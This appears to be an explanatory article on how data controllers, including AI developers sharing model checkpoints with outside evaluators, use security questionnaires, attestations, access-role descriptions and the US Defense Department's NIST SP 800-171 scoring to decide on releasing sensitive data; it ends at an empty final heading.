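# Security questionnaires and attestations in decisions to release sensitive data to outside evaluators

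## Why data controllers rely on what applicants say about their security

Security questionnaires and attestations are written assurances that an organisation gives about its own safeguards to obtain someone else's sensitive data. Here, the data controller is the body that decides who may receive the data, though the term has a narrower meaning in privacy law. The applicant is the person or organisation asking for access. Controllers can seldom inspect an applicant's computers, accounts and staff, so they decide largely on what the applicant tells them. Health agencies and defence departments have worked this way for years. Companies that build advanced AI models now face the same decision when outsiders ask to test those models.

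Suppose an external evaluator (a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices) wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It asks the developer for training records and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training. The developer has reasons to agree. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the AI companies in that industry body, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims, apply independent methods and add expertise. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability if they can only send prompts and read the replies than if they can examine the model's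 internals.

The developer cannot tell remotely whether the evaluator encrypts its laptops, whether two researchers share a password, or whether a contractor who left in the spring still has a working account. It could ask to send inspectors, but evaluations are short, and a thorough security inspection could easily take longer than the test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with several clients also has good reason to refuse, since an inspector from one AI company could see confidential information belonging to its rivals.

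### What the developer can ask for

An attestation, in which an accountable person signs a statement that specified safeguards are in place, is the easiest thing to ask for. It gives the developer a name and a record, but almost no information beyond what the developer itself wrote into the statement. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners from small Danish software firms about how they demonstrate their security to business customers. The paper leaves contractual agreements off its list of methods, on the ground that a contract does not actively provide assurance of the security in place. Much the same objection applies to a signed statement without supporting evidence.

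Completing a security questionnaire takes the applicant more work than signing an attestation. The applicant answers a set of questions about its safeguards, and the data controller reviews or scores the answers. The Danish firms reported questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions. The questions may follow a published standard such as NIST SP 800-171, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for sensitive but unclassified information held outside federal systems. An applicant that lacks some of the safeguards may offer a plan of action and milestones, a written plan with dates for putting them in place. Specific questions make it harder to overlook a gap, but the data controller still has only the applicant's description of its own security.

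The developer can then ask for documents. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance*, written for federal agencies that buy software, calls such evidence artifacts and distinguishes low-level ones, such as log entries, vulnerability scans and test results, from high-level ones that summarise a supplier's practices. Low-level artifacts are better evidence because they accumulate in the course of ordinary work, whereas anyone can write a policy document the week before an application. But they also go out of date. One of the Danish interviewees pointed out that a new vulnerability can make a penetration test (a simulated attack) obsolete an hour after the software's release.

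An outside audit may end in certification, an outside assessor's statement that the organisation meets a named standard. The people Asadi and colleagues interviewed generally regarded certification as one of the most reliable methods, and cost as the main barrier to it. One firm had worked through the requirements of ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but did not get certified because it was too expensive. Another interviewee said that a certified supplier still has to be trusted to do in daily work what it told the assessor.

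In the most demanding arrangement, the evaluator works inside the developer's own system, perhaps through a restricted software interface or in a supervised room, and the checkpoints stay where they are. Two technical forms are the trusted research environment, a controlled computing system where approved users analyse data without taking it away, and the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents are shielded even from the machine's operator. The developer then has to take much less on trust about how the evaluator stores data. But somebody has to build and staff such systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists in practice.

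The controller's conclusion rests less on the applicant's word at each step in this order, from signature to technical control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply a similar measure to audits of AI developers, where the outsider assesses the company. At the lower levels of their four-level assurance scale, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest level the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

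This order is rough. A certificate that covers the wrong part of an organisation may be less useful than an hour's video call in which the applicant opens its systems and answers questions about them, a method that some of the Danish firms used. Controllers also combine or substitute instruments, and often accept a questionnaire when a small applicant cannot afford an audit report. Whichever instruments it uses, the controller needs to know whose safeguards it is judging. It can learn this from an access-role description, which lists who will handle the data, in what capacity, for what task and with what permissions.

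### Three kinds of release

Research repositories have the longest experience of releasing sensitive data to outsiders. They release controlled-access data, which only approved applicants receive, for an approved purpose and under conditions. The data are typically health, genetic and census records, and the applicants are researchers and companies. A leak harms the privacy of the people in the data, who have no part in the arrangement between controller and applicant. Removing names does not eliminate this risk. Green and Ritchie (2023) explain in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that whether data count as anonymous depends on context, and that any estimate of the risk of re-identification rests on guesses about an attacker's motives, resources and prior knowledge. British law makes it a crime, with narrow exceptions, to try to re-identify people in anonymised data. That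 may deter a licensed researcher, but it does little to stop a stranger who finds the file on a lost laptop.

When AI developers release models and records to external evaluators, the main fear is theft. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They distinguish theft of the model itself from "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about the training to build something similar. The request at the start of this section exposes the developer to both. In their risk matrix, access to a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, access to training data carries a high risk of reconstruction, and both carry a high risk of accidental exposure. They describe these ratings as indicative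 and based partly on expert judgement, because companies disclose few incidents.

Theft of a model enables misuse, because anyone with a complete copy can retrain it to drop its safety behaviour, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

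The roles reverse when an AI developer applies for hazardous test data held by someone else. For example, the developer may want a set of expert questions and answers that measures whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the people who wrote the set have to decide whether the company will keep it secure. One possible harm is misuse of the contents, by a person or through a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how training on such material affects a model's abilities. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the broad group of organisms that includes humans, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Further training on sequences from human-infecting viruses made it better at predicting sequences it had not seen, and at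 predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The paper is about training data and proposes leaving the vast majority of biological data unrestricted, but a test set that contains the same kind of information could also be used to train a model.

The other harm is a spoiled test. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by recall, and the score no longer measures what it can do. An employee can cause this, perhaps without noticing, by copying the file to a shared folder that feeds the next training run, and the holder of the test may never find out. A company can therefore spoil the test even if it answers every question about hackers truthfully and well.

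### Three meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" has largely unrelated meanings across these fields. NIST's glossary gives two in a single entry. One is issuing a statement that someone has shown that certain requirements are met, and the other is a process in which hardware signs a set of measurements. Accountants use the word in another sense.

The signed promise is the sense that matters most for data release. NIST classifies these attestations by who makes them. An attestation is first-party (a self-attestation) if an organisation vouches for itself, second-party if its customer vouches for it, and third-party (also called certification) if an independent body does. The international definition assumes that someone has reviewed the evidence before the statement is issued, and in a self-attestation the reviewer is the applicant. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry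 in a standard technical vocabulary, notes that such an assurance carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. Any legal force must come from something else, such as a contract that repeats the promise or a law against false statements.

In accounting, attestation is a service in which an accountant reports on a subject or an assertion that another party is responsible for, under standards such as *AT Section 101* from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors. For example, a SOC 3 report on a service company's controls contains management's assertion that the controls were effective, a short description of the system, and the accountant's examination report, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An examination ends in an opinion, a review gives more limited assurance, and in an agreed-upon procedures engagement the accountant only reports the results of certain checks.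 A controller that receives an "attestation report" should check which of these it is. The American standards are under revision, but the changes described in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* would apply only to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029.

Remote attestation relies on hardware rather than a person's promise. A secure enclave's hardware measures the software running inside it and cryptographically signs the result. Before sending data, the data controller checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. A valid result is strong evidence of which program will receive the data, but it doesn't show whether the program is any good or whether someone reading its output will leak it, for example by photographing the screen.

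### The Five Safes and the reach of a questionnaire

Statistical offices worked out early how such promises fit with other protections. In 2003 the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a proposal to let academics analyse confidential records in a virtual laboratory. The proposal included a framework with four elements: projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 the framework had a fifth element, data, and a researcher in New Zealand later suggested the name Five Safes. Green and Ritchie phrase each element as a question for the controller, and a security questionnaire helps answer some of these questions much more than others.

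| Element | What the controller has to settle | What a security questionnaire can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate, lawful and ethical use of the data? | Little beyond plans for storage and disposal |
| People | How far can the controller trust the users? | Training, background checks and written procedures, but not whether staff follow them |
| Settings | How much protection does the environment give? | A good deal: storage, accounts, encryption and monitoring, as the applicant describes them |
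| Data | Is the level of detail right for the purpose? | Nothing; the controller decides this itself |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal something confidential? | Whether the applicant has a review procedure, but not what the results will contain |

The questionnaire is therefore mainly about the setting, and how much the controller needs one depends on who runs that setting. Green and Ritchie compare versions of the same dataset. In a secure research facility, the controller runs the computers, trains the users and checks everything that leaves, so it can leave the data almost intact after removing direct identifiers. With a licensed download, researchers use their own machines and the controller has only a licence and some online guidance to protect the data, so it removes detail, such as most of the geography. It does this because, according to the Five Safes website, researchers are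 sometimes careless or forgetful and data owners have to assume that things can go wrong. Institutions that have accepted signed undertakings for two decades thus prepare their data on the assumption that the undertakings may be broken.

An AI developer has less room to do the same. A statistical office can replace a postcode with a region and still have a useful dataset, but an evaluator needs the real checkpoint, and a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't work if that knowledge is removed. The developer can still limit what it shares to some extent, by releasing fewer checkpoints or summarised training records. Green and Ritchie recognise that when the detail in the data is fixed beforehand, the other elements have to adjust to it. For models and hazardous test sets, security therefore depends mostly on people and settings, the two elements that a controller most often judges from the applicant's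 own description.

People and setting also depend on each other. How likely a user is to make a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work depends on the user's training. Green and Ritchie write the relation as *safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)*, where the vertical bar means "given". They reject *safe use = f(people, setting)*, in which a controller can score each separately and trade a weakness in one against a strength in the other. A questionnaire that awards points for encryption in one section and for staff training in another doesn't measure how the system and its users affect each other.

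When evaluators work on the developer's own servers, the developer has much less need to ask about storage but must still ask about accounts. In Hurel and colleagues' matrix, stolen credentials and access left open after the work ends amplify the other threats at every level of access. Someone who steals an evaluator's password can reach a checkpoint that has never left the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues' remedies for stolen credentials include a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's "security posture" before the developer grants any access.

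## Describing who will have access, and in what role

An external evaluator that asks for the checkpoints of an unreleased model could be two people in one office or a dozen in three countries, some of them on short contracts. The access-role description lists these people by name, with their roles and purpose. It should also give their employer, the data they want, where they will keep it and for how long, and any collaborators elsewhere. The developer uses this information to decide whether to grant access, and then to set up accounts.

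### From the form to the account

The developer needs names so that it can close a person's account or trace a leak to them. The EU applies the same idea under the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers study large online platforms' internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. If the data stay in a secure processing environment, which is much like a trusted research environment, its operator must document that every researcher has a unique user identity and that it keeps logs of who used the system. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* describes a similar process for data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each person completes security training and signs a user agreement before the university sets up access, and can then open the data only on a device that the university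 manages.

The developer uses the employer's name to identify who can answer for the evaluators and who will know when one of them leaves. The name doesn't distinguish between members of a team, so the form also includes each person's role. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their task requires. Reading a model's files, running the model, retraining it and exporting results are separate permissions, and few people need all of them.

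The developer has to read the purpose and the list of data together. A plan to measure whether the model can break into a computer network is a reason to run the checkpoints, but not to see the training records unless the evaluator also wants to know whether the test problems appeared in the training data. Software can't enforce a purpose well, because an account that can run one test on a model can usually run another. The developer enforces it indirectly, by choosing which files to share and by checking the logs.

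If the evaluator works on the developer's servers, the developer can enforce the end date by closing the account. But if the evaluator has downloaded a copy, closing the account does not remove it, and the developer must rely on the evaluator's promise to delete it. European regulators must consider storage periods, destruction plans and backup policies when they set the terms of access, and every request they send to a platform must include the dates on which access begins and ends.

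Collaborators at another organisation have a different employer, use different computers and may have a separate contract. If a developer approves access for "the evaluator and its partners", it doesn't know everyone it has approved.

### Who vouches for a role

Most of these answers are claims that one party makes about another. Genomics has a standard for recording such claims in a form that computers can check, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) Passport. A passport is a bundle of visas, each a digitally signed statement about a user. The service that controls access to the data checks the signatures and confirms that it trusts the organisations behind each statement before it grants access.

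The standard defines five types of visa. AffiliationAndRole gives the user's position at an institution, such as faculty at Stanford's medical school. ResearcherStatus records that someone has recognised the user as a researcher by a stated standard. AcceptedTermsAndPolicies records that the user or their organisation has accepted particular terms. ControlledAccessGrants records approval to access a specific dataset. LinkedIdentities connects accounts that belong to the same person, so that visas issued to different accounts can be combined.

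A visa can also contain a field called "by", which records who made the claim. Two visas may both describe a user as Stanford faculty and deserve very different amounts of trust:

| Value of "by" | Who stands behind the claim | How the claim could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| self | The user | The user exaggerates, or hasn't updated an old claim |
| peer | Someone with the same role at the organisation making the claim | Colleagues do each other a favour |
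| system | The organisation's stored records | The record is wrong, or nobody has entered a departure yet |
| so (signing official) | A person with formal authority to bind the organisation | The official signs without checking, or the facts change afterwards |
| dac (data access committee) | The body that decides on access | The committee knows the application better than the applicant's current job |
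| missing | Unknown | A service whose policy requires a particular voucher must reject the visa |

GA4GH lets each data controller decide who may vouch for a user. A signing official gives the controller an institution to hold responsible, while a personnel database may show sooner that someone has left. In GA4GH's sample passport, either is acceptable for one dataset. The digital signature protects a visa against forgery and alteration but does not make the claim in it more credible, so a claim that users make about themselves still rests only on their word.

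In the same sample, a committee has approved a researcher for a dataset on condition that her passport also contains a valid visa for her faculty position. If she leaves and the university stops renewing that visa, the approval stops working without the committee having to make a new decision.

Renewal is only useful if somebody checks the facts again. In the sample, the Stanford official made the statement about the researcher's position some 50 weeks before the issuer produced the visa that carries it. A controller can guard against this by limiting the age of the claim as well as the life of the visa. It grants access for a requested period only if

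*now + requested period < min(visa expiry, date of claim + maximum age)*

If the service set a maximum age of 90 days, it would refuse the sample visa even though the visa has two weeks left. If a decision depends on several visas, the earliest of these limits applies. The service grants no new access after expiry, but removing access that a user already has may take a little longer.

A passport also gives broader access than least privilege would allow. In a design proposal for such systems, the software project CALYPR has a committee grant access to a whole dataset, with no separate approval for individual files. A researcher who needs one file therefore gets all of them, unless the controller divided the dataset beforehand.

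### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act puts a regulator between the applicant and the company that holds the data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says each researcher must show that they are affiliated with a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, can protect the data, need the requested data for the requested period, have a purpose connected with systemic risks in the EU (harm to elections, for example), and have committed to publishing the results free of charge.

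The evidence for researchers' claims varies in strength. The European Commission suggests that they support a claim of affiliation with an employment contract, a claim of security with a letter from the research organisation confirming that they will have suitable safeguards, and a claim of independence from commercial interests with a declaration. In GA4GH's terms, a university official may vouch for the security, but researchers vouch for their own independence.

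The regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for most of the large platforms is Ireland, decides whether to grant access. Researchers may apply through the regulator in their own country, which gives only a preliminary opinion. The deciding regulator normally has 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with the terms of access, and the platform can ask for amendments. The regulator can later end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions. Under the Law Reform Commission's text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009*, the researcher then has 14 days to ask for a review.

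In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications, their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing on five of the seven points. The three applicants worked at two Dutch universities but failed to prove they were researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They also failed to show that they met the security requirements, although they submitted the kind of plans that had satisfied research funders.

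This is the applicants' own account of a request made before the regulators had published much guidance. The universities lacked proof of their security in the form the regulator needed, but the account gives no reason to think that the security itself was poor. Goanta and Iamnitchi now regard such a request as an application by the institution and think lawyers, security officers and data protection officers should take part from the beginning. A project with several universities also needs contracts between them and an agreement on who is liable for a security incident.

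Few others had got further by mid-2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that 49 applications were under assessment as of 19 May. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson from around that time, the Irish regulator had not yet sent a reasoned request to any platform. At a Paris event in November, covered in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a Commission official said that regulators and researchers still needed to understand each other's culture better.

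A slow regulator may still be better for applicants than a company that judges them itself. For data that are already public, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act leaves the vetting to the platforms. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 percent of requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). It fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and in July 2026 it accepted remedies that include a new vetting process (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*). AI developers who choose their own evaluators are in X's position, because they hold the records and could be harmed by what an outsider finds in them. Repeated demands for more detail about roles can be a real precaution or a way of refusing. Article 40 now applies directly to ChatGPT, which has been designated as a very large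 search engine (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes from a September 2026 conference).

### Tiers of access for auditors

An AI company must decide how much each person it admits needs to see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tiers of access for auditors who report to the company's board, whether they are employees or outside specialists. Generalist auditors could read governance documents, policies, and personnel and finance records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators could examine model weights, records of simulated attacks, tests for dangerous capabilities and forensic evidence from security incidents. They would work in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network connection and no export of data.

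The clean room's remote desktop blocks the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the evaluator does. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, the evaluator has to come to a secure room at the developer's headquarters. The developer can also limit the length of access and the number of queries. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI has already given Apollo Research time-limited and rate-limited access to the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

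Interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, which show how staff actually work, fall between the two tiers. They are too sensitive for ordinary corporate access but don't need a clean room. Gomez and colleagues cover them in a separate scheme based on the type of information, which recommends controlled access and supervised review. They also acknowledge a drawback of tight restrictions, which is that auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a safeguard is well designed but not whether it works in practice. The access granted under least privilege therefore has to depend on the conclusion the auditor is supposed to reach. The research organisation METR, for example, needed only documents to give an opinion on OpenAI's method for testing one model.

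### A five-person team

Suppose the evaluator in the cyberattack example sends five people for three weeks. It wants to test several checkpoints and find out whether the training records contained the test problems. The team works in the developer's clean room, except for the governance reviewer, who needs only documents. A complete ban on export would trap the findings inside, so a reviewer at the developer checks for confidential material before anything leaves the clean room. An illustrative set of permissions might look like this:

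| Role | May read | May run | May export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | Test plan, scores and draft findings | Nothing | The final report, after review |
| Machine-learning engineer | Checkpoints and logs of the test runs | The checkpoints, including further training in the clean room | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity specialist | Transcripts of the model's attempts at attack tasks | Prompts to the model, up to a daily limit | Nothing |
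| Data analyst | Training records and test scores | Analysis scripts, without access to the model | Summary tables, after review |
| Governance reviewer | Safety policies and testing procedures | Nothing | Notes, under a confidentiality agreement |

The most senior person has no access to the model, because supervising the tests doesn't require it. The engineer and the analyst would both belong to the tier that Gomez and colleagues call technical, but they need access to almost entirely different things. If one person did both jobs, a single stolen password would expose the developer to theft of the model and what Hurel and colleagues call capability reconstruction.

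Separating the roles slows the work. If the engineer notices a suspiciously good score, she has to ask the analyst whether the problem appeared in the training records. An evaluator with only two technical staff can't divide the work this way, so the developer has to accept the combined access or drop one of the questions. The accounts close at the end of the third week. The lead might keep access to the draft findings for another week to finish the report, but finishing it doesn't require access to the checkpoints.

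### What the list of roles can miss

A job title is a poor guide to what someone can do. GA4GH warns that "faculty" means a researcher at one institution, a teacher at another and someone who works with students at a third. Leaving out someone whose title seems unimportant may be more dangerous than listing an ambiguous title. The evaluator's system administrator is not one of the five people listed, but could probably read the governance reviewer's notes on the evaluator's server. The developer should therefore ask who administers each system that will hold its data, as well as who will use the data.

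Shared accounts undo the separation shown in the table. If the engineer lends the analyst her login, the analyst can reach the checkpoints, and everything he does is logged under her name. Giving each person their own account doesn't prevent this, but it makes lending a login a clear breach of the rules.

The cybersecurity specialist might be a freelancer the evaluator hired for this project. The evaluator can confirm the contract but may know little about the freelancer's laptop or other clients. Virginia Tech's device rule would reduce the uncertainty about equipment, because the freelancer could connect only from a managed machine. A subcontracted company is harder to handle because it may assign different employees to the work each week.

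An accurate list becomes wrong when staff change. At Virginia Tech, a research team has to remove a departing member in the NIH's system and also make sure that the person loses access to the university's computing environment. The university asks each project once a year to confirm that it still complies. If a team forgets to end someone's access to the computing environment just after that check, the account could stay open for most of a year. Alliancy reports that France's committee on statistical confidentiality, which handles nearly 750 requests a year, is considering broader approvals combined with continuous checks on how people use the data. These checks could catch an account that is used after its owner has left, but they would miss an unused one unless somebody compared the accounts with the staff list.

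These forms were not designed for AI agents. If the engineer lets an agent work through her account, it has all of her permissions and can read far more in an hour than she could. An agent that runs on another company's servers may also send the data there, and the request doesn't name that company. The clean room blocks this by cutting off the outside network, but the governance reviewer's ordinary corporate access doesn't. None of GA4GH's five standard visas indicates that software is acting for the user, so the passport would be valid and the logs would show the engineer's name. The developer could instead require a separate account for each agent, with a named person responsible for it and narrower permissions than that person has. Organisations can propose custom GA4GH visa types, which could carry that information.

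## How security questionnaires are written, answered and scored

The access-role description identifies who will handle a developer's checkpoints, and the security questionnaire covers the accounts, laptops and servers those people will use. The developer can write the questions itself or start from a template. *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 2020) surveyed 154 people who assess suppliers. Fewer than a fifth used an industry-standard questionnaire unchanged, about 40 percent had adapted one, and about as many said they had written their own. About 70 percent asked between 11 and 100 questions.

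### Choosing a template

Universities that buy software use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which volunteers from universities and their suppliers maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) for cloud services. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation concerned with supplier risk, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), which companies use to assess many kinds of suppliers.

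| | HECVAT | CAIQ | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 321 questions, of which a supplier answers those that apply | 283 questions on 207 controls, with a shorter Lite version | A library of 1,855 questions; about 825 to 855 in Core and 126 to 150 in Lite |
| Audience | Universities and colleges | Customers and auditors of cloud providers | Companies assessing suppliers, with Lite for lower risks and Core for medium to high ones |
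| Who decides which answer is right | The volunteers, but each university can overrule them | The questions follow the Alliance's own list of controls | The buyer |
| Evidence | The supplier's explanations, and more if the university asks | None from outside for a self-assessment; an outside assessment for the next level | Whatever the buyer asks for |
| Price | Free | Free | Paid licence |

The HECVAT count comes from SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT*, and the CAIQ count comes from Skoutaris (2026), *CCM v4.1 Transition Timeline*. ComplyDog's *What is a SIG questionnaire* explains that published SIG counts disagree partly because the SIG changes every year. According to Rescana, the 2026 edition added an intermediate version called Detail. Shared Assessments' *Which SIG Should I Use* (2023) recommends the Lite version as a first look before a deeper assessment.

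The templates differ most in what happens after the supplier answers. A completed CAIQ can go into the Alliance's public registry as a Level 1 self-assessment, which Somody (2026), in *CSA STAR v4.1 Explained*, describes as the required first step towards Level 2 certification. A buyer using the SIG has to do more work because the templates come without correct answers, as ServiceNow warns its customers in *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment*. EDUCAUSE, the association for university IT, says in *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* that most universities will accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report instead of a HECVAT. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accountant examines how a company's controls worked over a period.

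None of the three fits an evaluator that borrows a checkpoint for three weeks. Their questions are about a product or service the applicant sells, and the evaluator may not sell one. The Alliance's newer questionnaire for AI systems has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), but it is better suited to a company that runs AI services in the cloud. A developer would probably do better to take a few dozen questions from a template and add its own about model files.

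If the developer bases its questions on a standard, it should also name the edition, because two applicants that both "follow NIST SP 800-171" may be working from different sets of requirements. NIST published its procedures for checking Revision 3, *Assessing CUI Security Requirements*, in May 2024, but the US Defense Department still scores contractors against Revision 2.

### Wording the questions

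"Do you use multi-factor authentication?" is a poor question. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app. An evaluator can truthfully answer yes if it requires MFA for email but not for the server that holds the checkpoints, if it turned MFA on yesterday, or if it exempts its system administrator.

A developer could ask this instead:

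> List every account that could open our checkpoints, including those of administrators, contractors and automated services. For each system that stores the checkpoints or controls access to them, state which second factor it requires, when you made it compulsory, and which accounts are exempt. Attach an export of the login settings, no more than 30 days old.

The evaluator now has to find the administrator's account before it can answer. The type of second factor matters because some are easier to steal than others, and the date shows whether the rule has had time to become routine. Asking about exemptions makes them easier to admit. The developer can compare the answer with the export, although the evaluator still chooses which system the export comes from.

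Subtle flaws in a question's wording can make the answers misleading. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published some of the questions it asks clients. One asks for the company's *target* time for fixing serious software flaws, so a company that aims for a week and takes two months can give the same answer as one that meets its target. Another asks at once whether a security monitoring team works around the clock, detects attacks in several ways, can contain them, uses current threat intelligence and continuously improves its processes. Neither yes nor no accurately describes a company that meets four of these five conditions, and almost any company could claim that it continuously improves its processes.

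The evaluator may need an afternoon to answer the longer MFA question, and the developer can't score the reply automatically. It therefore makes sense to use longer questions for the four or five safeguards the release depends on, and short questions for the rest.

### Finding the person who knows

EDUCAUSE advises suppliers to have whoever knows the product best answer the HECVAT, which may mean passing it between several people. In the five-person evaluation, the team lead probably receives the form, but the system administrator knows which accounts exist, the office manager knows who left in the spring, and the cloud provider knows how it encrypts its disks. If the lead answers everything from memory, some answers may be wrong even though they are honest. The form should therefore allow "don't know" and ask for the name of whoever supplied each important answer.

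A firm's confidence in its security is a weak substitute for checking it. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) found that a large majority of respondents felt protected to some or a great extent against the listed attacks, yet 23 percent reported an incident in the past year. A well-protected firm can still have an incident, so these results are not necessarily contradictory, although the paper treats them that way. The lack of auditing is a better reason to doubt the respondents' confidence. 37 percent said their organisations never have security audits of any kind, which leaves them little basis for judging their defences.

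The developer needs direct evidence for the most important answers, such as a list of accounts, a recent vulnerability scan or a demonstration of a login. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of the Defense Department's certification rules, does not accept drafts, working papers or unapproved policies as evidence. The evaluator may reasonably refuse to send some evidence, since a list of its unfixed flaws would help an attacker, but it could show the scan on a video call instead.

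### The Defense Department's score

The US Defense Department turns answers about NIST SP 800-171 into a single number. Contractors that hold its sensitive but unclassified information need at least a self-assessment, normally no more than three years old. Under the department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points, the number of requirements in the standard, and loses points for each requirement it has not implemented.

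| Points lost | Number of requirements | Effect of leaving it out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of data | Controlling the use of removable media |
| 3 | 14 | A specific and confined effect | Encrypting data on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect | Preventing the reuse of account identifiers |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much is in place | MFA and encryption |
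| No score possible | 1 | Nothing to assess | A system security plan |

The two requirements in the fourth row are the only ones with built-in partial credit. A contractor loses 3 points if it requires MFA only for remote and privileged users, and 5 if it doesn't require MFA at all. It loses 3 if it encrypts data with a product that has not passed validation under FIPS, the federal standard for cryptography, and 5 if it doesn't encrypt at all. A contractor gets no score without a system security plan, which describes its systems and how each one meets the requirements.

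A contractor that has a plan and nothing else reaches the lowest possible score:

*110 − (42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 + 2 × 5) = 110 − 313 = −203*

The scale therefore runs from −203 to 110. Because the requirements carry different weights, a contractor that meets exactly half of them could score anywhere from −143 to 47. The federal regulation in force in June 2026 uses the same weights for the middle level of the department's certification programme.

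Suppose a twelve-person evaluator scores itself in this way and finds three gaps:

| Gap | Requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| It requires MFA for remote and administrator logins, but not for ordinary accounts in the office | 3.5.3 | 3 |
| It encrypts its data with a product that lacks FIPS validation | 3.13.11 | 3 |
| It has no procedure for protecting its systems when someone leaves | 3.9.2 | 5 |

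The evaluator's score is 110 − 11 = 99. It must also have a plan of action and milestones for each gap. These plans don't restore any points, because a requirement counts as unmet until the work is finished, but without them the evaluator would also fail requirement 3.12.2 and its score would drop to 96. The cheapest repair, writing and following a procedure for leavers, also adds the most points and would bring the score to 104. Validated encryption might require new software and would add only 3 points.

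### What the total conceals

A second applicant also scores 99. It does not control removable media (5 points), scan for vulnerabilities (5) or protect stored data (1). Anyone in its office could copy a checkpoint onto a memory stick. A third applicant scores 99 because it lacks eleven one-point items, such as login notices, screen locks and rules on password reuse. A developer worried about theft should treat these applicants very differently, but the department's supplier database shows officials the total score but not the value for each requirement.

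Adding up the points also doesn't account for how safeguards depend on each other. The department explains that if a contractor doesn't limit access to authorised users, all the other access-control requirements are ineffective. The contractor still loses only 5 points for that failure and can keep its points for those other requirements.

A contractor with a perfect score of 110 may still have open security gaps. The department counts a safeguard as implemented despite a "temporary deficiency" if the deficiency arose after the safeguard was in place and the contractor is fixing it under a proper plan, for example when a software update invalidates an encryption product's approval. It does the same for permanent exceptions, such as specialised laboratory equipment, if the security plan describes them. These rules are reasonable because complex systems always have some exceptions, but an evaluator's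 exception might be the machine on which it plans to run the checkpoint.

The score covers only the systems in the security plan. If the evaluator wrote its plan for the office network and later rents a cloud server for the checkpoint, the score does not cover that server. The department rates its confidence in any self-assessment as "Low", because the contractor generated the score itself, and some contractors have reported false scores.

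### From a score to a decision

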